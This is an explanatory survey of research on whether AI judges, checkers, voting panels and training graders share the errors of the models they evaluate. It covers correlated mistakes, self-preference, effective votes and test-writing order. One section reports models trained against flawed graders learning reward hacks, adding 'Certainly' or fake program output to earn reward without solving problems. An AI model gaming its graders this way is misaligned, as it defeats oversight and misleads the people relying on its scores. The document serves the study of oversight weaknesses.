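Some pairs of models nearly always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models did so on 97% of the questions they both missed. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9% of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

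Picking a checker from another company gives limited protection. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the effect of sharing a company was 6.6 points and the effect of accuracy was 5.0 points.

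Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and the model it marks is right on 60%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 51%, so the judge would understate the weaker model's accuracy. The real judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, which lost points when they were right and the judge was wrong. This method is crude, since an LLM judge normally sees the answer and can reason about it before giving a verdict.

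### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Two models may choose the same "wrong" answer for reasons unrelated to how similar they are. The question may have one very tempting wrong option, or the answer key may be mistaken and both models may be right.

The one-in-three baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting. They rarely are, so two students who both missed a question would probably also choose the same wrong option more than a third of the time. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show that language models resemble each other more than they resemble other test-takers. Either way, a user who compares two chatbots will miss an error they share, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the question is misleading, a different model may choose the same wrong option.

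Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the whole result. Suppose two models both give the right answer whenever the key is wrong, and otherwise choose at random among the wrong options. They would agree on 60% of the questions they both appear to miss only if the key were wrong on 40% of those questions.

But a few mistakes in the key could explain why more accurate models agree more. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 questions in 100, and both models in each pair answer those 3 correctly:

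| | Questions both really get wrong | Questions both appear to get wrong | Agreement on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 30 | 33 | 39% |
| Two strong models | 3 | 6 | 67% |

All of these models choose at random when they are really wrong. Agreement still rises from 39% to 67% because mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of the strong models' apparent errors.

### Judges and similar models

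Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the sum of *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*) over a question's options, averaged over all questions, where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option *o*. Expected agreement is what two independent models as accurate as these two would show. If the models give the right option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *n* options, expected agreement equals *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*n* − 1).

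Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. Independent models have a κ of 0, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models the same 8,707 questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate κ, their measure of similarity between models. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

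Accurate models tend to resemble good judges and also deserve high scores, so some of this correlation is harmless. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Accuracy doesn't explain the remaining preference for similar models, but errors in the answer key could contribute to it. When the judge and the model it is grading share a right answer that the key marks wrong, κ rises and the judge appears more lenient.

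Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend. But the models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies partly repeat each other. Neither study rules out mistakes in the answer key as the cause.

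### Checking relatives and strangers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both producers and checkers. They measured how much a checker helps by its *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = share of passed answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The producer in the first section's table is right 80% of the time. The gain is 13.0 points if the checker catches 70% of its mistakes and 5.1 points if the checker catches 30%.

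Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family (the same series of models), and most from a checker in another family. The models that were best at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share from models in other families.

This study deals with mistaken answer keys better than the leaderboard studies do, because two of its nine task sets don't need an answer key. These are sudoku and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. A program can check any solution to either puzzle against the rules. Self-checking produced little gain on any of the nine sets.

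Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. A strong model makes its own errors on questions it finds hard, while the other models it checks are mostly weaker and make many of their errors on questions it can solve. It would therefore catch fewer of its own errors even if it had no particular bias toward accepting them. Its own answers also leave less room for improvement, since a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points in accuracy.

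Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why self-checking adds little. Newer models often check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check by the same model may repeat one it has already done. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### The same wrong answers for every checker

A fairer test gives several checkers the same wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. They collected each model's wrong answers on five datasets and had all six models judge every answer. Each check took place in a new conversation, and the checker saw the image, the question and the answer, but not which model had written the answer.

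All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of the other models. Jin and colleagues adjusted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, were then 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, depending on the model, when the checker had produced the wrong answer itself. A checker that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would thus accept 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

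This design rules out the explanation that some cases are hard for all the models. If an error were equally convincing to all six, the other five would accept it as often as the model that produced it did. The design does not rule out mistakes in the answer key. If the key marks a right answer wrong, a model that gave that answer has good reason to accept it again, while a model that reached a different answer may reject it.

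A further test suggests that the models were solving the problem again instead of checking the answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to start over, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. The earlier formula for a producer and a checker gives a high miss rate here because the checker fails on the same cases as the producer.

The checkers in this study were also lenient in general, accepting an average of 71.0% of their own models' wrong answers. That figure is specific to medical images and small models. For five of the six models, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general image questions.

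### Errors in a model's own reply

Many systems have a model review its work in the same conversation that produced it, which may cause a different problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected a user's message that gave 1 + 1 as 3, but when its own reply began with that answer, it stopped there without correcting it.

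Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's reply / success rate when it is in the user's message)

where success means reaching the right final answer. If a model succeeds 80% of the time with the user's error and 28.4% with its own, the blind spot is 64.5%, which was the average for 14 open models. The question, the error and the answer key are the same in both conditions, so neither difficulty nor a mistaken key can explain the difference.

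Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The 14 models tested did not include *reasoning models*, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering and whose training examples contain many corrections. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, found that self-correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which tested newer models, concluded that they are increasingly able to correct themselves, though further rounds of correction bring smaller improvements.

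But the models could usually recognise the planted errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had really made and failed to correct. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Starting a new conversation, or presenting the work as somebody else's, therefore seems to solve only the smaller part of the problem. The models may have missed the remaining errors because they couldn't recognise them, regardless of where they appeared.

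### Preferring one's own work

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own work above other work of the same quality. Some leaderboards try to avoid it by leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking, but the results from Goel and colleagues suggest that the judge will still favour models similar to itself. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it.

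A judge that prefers its own work isn't biased if that work is better, so a test needs an outside measure of quality. The research group Epoch AI has one. It gives models tasks from its own daily work and judges the results by the standards it has for its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including two of the strongest current ones, met those standards. If the models also graded this work, comparing their grades with Epoch's would show whether they overrate it. Having them grade one another's work too would show whether a model favours its own output or AI output in general. The sample would be small, since an October round of the project had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

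### Checkers that reject too much

The leniency that Jin and colleagues found is not universal. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked twelve language models to tell real academic citations from fake ones without looking anything up. Some of the results were:

| Checker | Fake citations caught | Real citations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
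| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught almost the same share of fakes, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected more than four times as many real citations. Some small models had few blind spots only because they rejected more than 95% of all citations, which made their verdicts useless. Rewording the instructions changed the share of real citations that a given model rejected by 10 to 37 percentage points.

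GPT-5.1 had written some of the fake citations, including invented papers and false titles attached to real authors. As a checker, it caught at least 74% of each of these two types. This differs from catching its own unintended mistakes, because the experimenters had asked it to write fakes. GPT-5.1 also rejected 41% of real citations, so it would have caught many fakes anyway. Still, the result shows that a model can reject the kind of material it produces.

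Almost all of the twelve models still did worst on the same two kinds of error, real papers with the wrong authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. Spotting these takes exact knowledge of the publication record, which a checker without a database is unlikely to have. The models come from seven developers, so the difficulty of the task seems a better explanation for these shared blind spots than similarity between the models.

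### When verdicts shape the output

A false acceptance does more damage when a system uses the verdict to decide what to do next. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Of the answers that started out wrong, 66.9% to 96.0% were still wrong at the end and accepted by the checker, depending on the dataset. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

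In reinforcement learning, the verdicts change the model itself. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times. A grader gives every attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program calculates

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the grader gives every attempt at a problem the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

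Several earlier analyses treated the grader's errors as random and concluded that they mostly slow training down. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors instead. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect grader, the models improved from about 20% right to about 90%. Egashira and colleagues then built particular errors into the grader:

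| Grader's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Gives the wrong verdict at random | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, but similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

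The models learned to avoid a format that the grader rejected, so false rejections only wasted time. False acceptances let them earn the reward without solving the problem. They exploited "Certainly" by adding it to mostly correct working, and "python" by writing something that looked like a program followed by an invented result.

A grader's error rate before training did not predict the results of training. In one comparison, one grader accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, while another accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results. When a grader accepted near misses in both directions, its false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, because the model had learned to produce the near misses that the grader accepted. A grader's catch rate before training may therefore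 be a poor guide to its catch rate afterwards.

How harmful an accepted phrase was depended largely on how often the model used it at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Common phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse, while rare ones faded away. If this also holds for LLM judges, shared blind spots are especially dangerous in training, because the producer already makes these errors often and the judge accepts them.

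Egashira and colleagues inserted all of these errors by hand, and a real judge's blind spots may be harder for a model to exploit. They also found that using a perfect grader for one step in ten mostly restored accuracy where it had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using one every second step.

More attempts per problem don't reliably cancel a grader's errors. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model attempt 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each and marked the answers with rule-based graders. The graders' errors on attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.530, so for averaging out errors, eight attempts were equivalent to only 1.70 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530)). The attempts often share an answer format that the grader handles badly, such as a fraction or a square root, though Xin notes that some problems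 may also be harder than others.

### Testing whether better models share more mistakes

The leaderboard studies found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, but they can't fully separate this effect from errors in the answer keys. A decisive experiment would need problems whose answers a program can calculate and that take about as much work to check as to solve, such as long sums without a calculator. Sudoku would be a poor choice because a good checker would catch nearly every error, whichever model made it.

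The experimenters would choose models from several companies at each of several levels of capability. Stronger models would get longer sums, so that every model got about 30% of them wrong. All the models at one level would then judge the same wrong answers in new conversations, without being told which model had produced them. A program would also create other wrong answers to the same sums by changing a digit or dropping a carry, and the models would judge those too.

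The experiment would compare how often checkers miss the models' errors with how often they miss errors planted by the program. If checkers missed a larger share of the models' errors, the difficulty of the sums could not explain it, because the sums would be the same. If that gap also widened from each level to the next, better models would share more mistakes. If it stayed the same, the trend on the leaderboards would probably have come from their questions or answer keys. The planted errors would have to look plausible, or the gap would only show that they were easy to spot.

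This would establish a trend but not its cause. Goel and colleagues point out that proving that similarity itself is the cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which they call an open problem. One approach would be to train pairs of equally capable models from scratch, some pairs on the same data and some on separate data, and compare how often each model accepts its partner's mistakes.

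## Do panels of different models supply independent opinions?

If a single checker may share the producer's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to ask several different models and take a vote. The hope rests on the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, *k*, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Then

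chance that the majority is right = the sum of C(*k*, *j*) *pʲ*(1 − *p*)*ᵏ⁻ʲ* over every *j* greater than *k*/2

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters from *k*. If *p* is above one half, the chance rises towards certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90% and a majority of 25 98%.

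Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Cohere, applied the idea to LLM judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Most developers then relied on one large judge, such as GPT-4, but the team used a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards any one model's own output and cost less than a seventh as much.

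A panel can beat one expensive judge even if its members' errors are not independent. Such a panel might be worth far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent opinions a panel of models supplies. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the right answer. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

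All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If they had erred independently, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. As a result, the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about one of every 5,000 unanimous verdicts.

Kohli summarises the overlap as an *effective number of votes*. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose that every judge's score has variance *v* and that two judges' scores have an average correlation of *φ*. The average score of *k* judges combines *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, so its variance is

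[*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*φv*] / *k*² = *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*] / *k*

The average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

For Kohli's nine judges, the correlation *φ* was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, no panel, however large, could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

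Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. The average correlation was 0.047 lower between model families than within them, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, and a judge marked wrong on those may be siding with a large minority. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two replies, where the right answers were fixed in advance.

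Kohli also sorted the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, to test whether shared difficulty explains the overlap. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. But this measure may understate the role of difficulty, because the pairs that are hard for language models are not necessarily the ones people disagree about.

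People's opinions aren't independent by this measure either. On the three datasets Kohli used, panels of ten people, simulated from the human labels, had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The models' figure was about half as high, though the comparison favours the humans because their own labels determined the right answers.

### Newer and larger panels

Kohli's panel included models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which much stronger models have since replaced. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three datasets with 32 judges, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 32 judges together had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

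Solving the formula for the average correlation gives 0.43 to 0.49 for the larger panel, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's. Some of the increase may come from having as many as five models from one company. Even so, newer models are still correlated on this task.

Li and colleagues also show that a panel's usefulness depends on its purpose. They tested how closely the share of judges choosing each label matched the share of people choosing it, rather than whether the judges chose the most common human label. In matching those shares, 32 judges were as accurate as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people. Doubling the panel to 64 would add the equivalent of at most about a tenth of a person.

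Choosing panel members well helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy, but the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate because the strong judges they replaced had duplicated one another's judgments. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

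### Does the panel beat its best member?

A low effective number of votes would matter less if the panel's verdicts were still better than any one judge's. In several studies they were not:

| Study and task | Judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first sentence dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second sentence dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
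| Kohli, choosing the better reply | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Shu, judging short programs | 7 | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| *SLMJury*, judging whether answers are right | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The program-judging result comes from *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026). The last row comes from *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, and shows the best of ten possible panels of three.

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight. Shu's seven judges ranged in accuracy from 58.5% to 87.2%, so the weaker ones could often outvote the best. Comparing panels with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panels, because identifying that judge requires labelled answers, and the top score on one set of items is usually partly luck. But luck can't explain a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items.

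Some panels do outperform their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, cites earlier work on grading exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best of the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

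The effective number of votes is therefore not enough to decide whether to use a panel. It measures how much averaging evens out the judges' errors, but a vote's accuracy also depends on how good the judges are and which cases they get wrong. When Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of a program's tests, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, but the effective number hardly changed, going from 2.61 to 2.57. Replacing one vote can change the outcome only when the panel splits four to three, and the effective number averages over all the programs, so it barely reflects a gain confined to those cases.

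A checker can have high accuracy and still miss most errors if most of the work it checks is right. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of a grammar benchmark in which 5.5% of the sentence pairs were faulty. The models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. An LLM panel flagged 1.7% of all pairs, so it would have missed more than two-thirds of the faulty ones even if every flag had been correct.

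### A judge built differently

All of these panels consisted of ordinary language models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of judge, called a *decision model*, would make different mistakes. A decision model receives a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies.

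Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The overlap expected by chance was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. The language models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

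This overlap undermines a common way to save money, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. With the fast language models as the second judge, this arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when Rao and Callison-Burch picked the confidence threshold in hindsight.

The judges may all have misunderstood the human raters' standards in the same way. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, the human ratings used as the reference are partly at fault. For 72 confident errors, Jev's answer could be compared with several people's ratings, and those people had disagreed among themselves on 62 of them.

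These judges may also not differ much from one another. The Decider is a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with further training, and some of its training examples carry labels from a close relative of one of the three language models. Its results did diverge on one set, essays by English learners, where one version matched the human ratings 51.0% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for the language models. Changing only the output format may add little independence, but training on different examples might add more.

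### Programs written by coding agents

Disputed ratings matter less when a computer can run the work and compare the results. Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment using five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

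At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs expected if their failures had been independent. Under the specification, the programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that covers them. Many of the faulty programs wrongly used the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), a circle of radius 1 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

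Some of the other "failures" came from an ambiguous clause in the specification, which left unclear whether to measure an angle on the inside or the long way round. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can differ in borderline cases because the specification treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Ron and colleagues' reference program used the inside angle, so programs that made the other choice failed. There was no outside authority to consult, so those cases show disagreement with the researchers' reading rather than clear errors.

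Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The benefit of voting looks smaller when compared with choosing one good program. Of the 48 single programs, 27 (56%) never failed, so voting raised the chance of a flawless result by only 12 percentage points. Every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests was flawless, though nobody could have known that without the million-input test.

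The reported totals exactly fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs fail together on the same 419 inputs and two others fail together on another ten. The circle mistake probably caused the large group's failures, in which case the ambiguous clause caused at most ten of the 429 shared failures. In this pattern, 37.5% of the programs fail on the 419 inputs, and so do 31% of the groups of three, because they contain at least two of those programs. Voting therefore gave little protection against the most common mistake.

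Outvoting a single program accounts for more than four-fifths of the drop in the average from 387 to 131. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, nearly all of them inputs that every other program handled correctly.

The programs would be more useful as checks on one another. If a developer investigated every disagreement instead of accepting the majority answer, the large group's mistake would go unnoticed only when all three programs shared it, which happens in 4.7% of the groups under the same pattern.

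In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Among the rest, a single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five.

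Votes among three and five programs achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language or the instructions made much less difference than changing the model. The best pair of models to combine reached 97%, but the stronger of the two reached 98% alone.

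Contest problems have precise specifications, so ambiguity is an unlikely explanation for these results. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed 16 different combinations of tests, but most made the same error. They relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. A user comparing only which tests each program failed would have overestimated how varied the mistakes were. The twelve models were mostly small or old, and stronger ones had less in common with the rest.

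### Judges that favour their own family

A mixed panel can still help cancel out individual judges' biases, which was part of Verga and colleagues' case for it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured one such bias using four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

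Awuni and colleagues compared how much support each model family's answers got from that family's own judge and from the other three judges, to avoid mistaking better answers for bias. In all four families, the answers got more support from their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for human ratings of the answers did not reduce the effect.

The choice of judges can therefore change which model wins. When one judge was from the same family as one of the two competitors, 18.5% of results differed from those of a balanced panel of all four families. Family preference does not explain all of those differences, because the judges were also inconsistent in other ways. For example, they picked a different winner 55.4% of the time when the order of the two answers was reversed. The models are also several generations old. Still, balancing the families and presenting each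 pair in both orders are simple precautions.

Balancing can cancel preferences that point in different directions, but it can't remove a mistake that every family makes.

### Counting votes that depend on each other

Another response is to keep the panel and count its votes more cleverly. If two judges nearly always agree, the second one's vote adds little, and a good rule should discount it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, go further and treat the pattern of agreement as evidence. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets:

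P(votes | right answer is *y*) ∝ exp(Σ*ᵢ* *hᵢJᵢ* + Σ*ᵢⱼ* *WᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ*)

Here *Jᵢ* is judge *i*'s vote (0 or 1), *hᵢ* reflects that judge's own voting tendency, and *Wᵢⱼ* reflects how strongly judges *i* and *j* tend to vote alike. Both *h* and *W* can depend on the right answer, *y*.

Suppose two judges each vote 1 half the time, whatever the right answer is, so one judge's vote alone gives no information about the answer. Suppose also that they agree 90% of the time when the right answer is 0, but only 10% of the time when it is 1. The probability that both vote 1 is then 45% when the answer is 0 and 5% when it is 1. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, two votes for 1 make 0 nine times as likely as 1.

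Balasubramanian and colleagues used ten judges from four companies to compare this method with a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. The method raised accuracy from 82.0% to 91.2% in rating search results, from 69.4% to 79.2% in detecting toxic text and from 73.7% to 80.1% in assessing summaries. A simpler version, in which *W* does not depend on the answer, did slightly better on the summaries, at 80.6%.

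Kohli is more pessimistic. Two established methods that weight judges by their estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third, which accounts for correlations, closed 20.6% on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Kohli concludes that no weighting can extract a third independent opinion from about two votes' worth of information. This is too strong as a general claim, because the example of the two judges shows that combinations of votes can contain information that an average correlation misses.

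But when all nine of Kohli's judges agree, the votes look the same whether the judges are right or wrong, so no counting rule can separate the correct verdicts from the mistaken ones. A rule might learn to treat a unanimous "contradiction" as less reliable, since these judges overused that label, but it still couldn't identify which of those verdicts are wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues' method also learns from the votes without an answer key, so it has no direct way to detect a mistake that most of the judges make consistently.

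### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel of three equally priced judges costs about three times as much as one of them alone. In *SLMJury*, the best panel's advantage of 0.06 percentage points amounts to six more correct verdicts in 10,000. Those 10,000 verdicts require 20,000 extra model calls, or more than 3,000 for each additional correct verdict.

A convincing test would start with labelled examples of the producer's real errors. Experimenters would use half of them to choose the best single judge, the panel's members and the rule for combining their votes, then compare the judge with the panel on the other half. The single judge would have the same total budget as the panel, to allow for a stronger model or more reasoning. Both would operate at the same false-rejection rate, since a panel can catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything. The panel would be worth using if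 it caught clearly more of the errors in the second half than the single judge did.

A panel might also help by showing which answers need a closer look. Kohli's panel was right 90.9% of the time when unanimous but only 63.1% of the time otherwise, so disagreement marked answers that were more likely to be wrong. Panel disagreement should again be compared with a signal that takes less compute, such as the best judge's own confidence, with each method sending the same number of answers for review. *JuryProbe* (2026) adds a precaution for cases where all the judges agree. It measures how often a panel jointly accepts facts that the experimenters have corrupted, and sends high-risk acceptances to a checker that consults evidence.

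## Does it help to give the checker different information from the producer?

The members of a panel usually get the same question and answer. A developer can instead keep one model and change the information it gets when it checks. The developer can hide the producer's work, so that the checker has to reach its own conclusion, or supply something the producer lacked, such as a fuller specification or a reference answer.

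### Tests written before and after the code

Coding agents often write a program first and then write its tests in the same conversation. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) examined whether this order matters. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for tasks from three benchmarks. The researchers kept only the faulty programs that failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests, since faults that cause more failures are easy to find.

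The models then wrote tests, either in the original conversation after the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test caught a fault if the faulty program failed it and the benchmark's correct program passed it. Tests written from the description alone caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. All five models did better without the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

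Starting a new conversation made little difference when it included the faulty program as well as the description. The catch rate was 13.2 points lower than with the description alone, about as low as when the original conversation continued. Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the program first or question its own tests didn't close the gap.

A test needs an input and an expected output. If the program is in the context, the model can work out the expected output by following the code. If the code has a bug that affects this output, the test will then expect the wrong result, and the faulty program will pass.

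Several of the results fit this explanation. Adding the task description raised the catch rate by only 1.9 points once a model could see the program. Tests written before and after the code both ran more than 95% of the programs' lines, so thoroughness doesn't explain the difference. Tests written from the description alone were often less likely to include an input that made the program go wrong, but they still caught more faults, which suggests that their expected outputs were more often right. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than a clear description paired with the faulty code.

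But the tests written from the description alone still missed three-quarters of these faults. Hiding the code keeps the checker from seeing the producer's answer, but a model that misread the description once may misread it again.

### Replacing the code with a description

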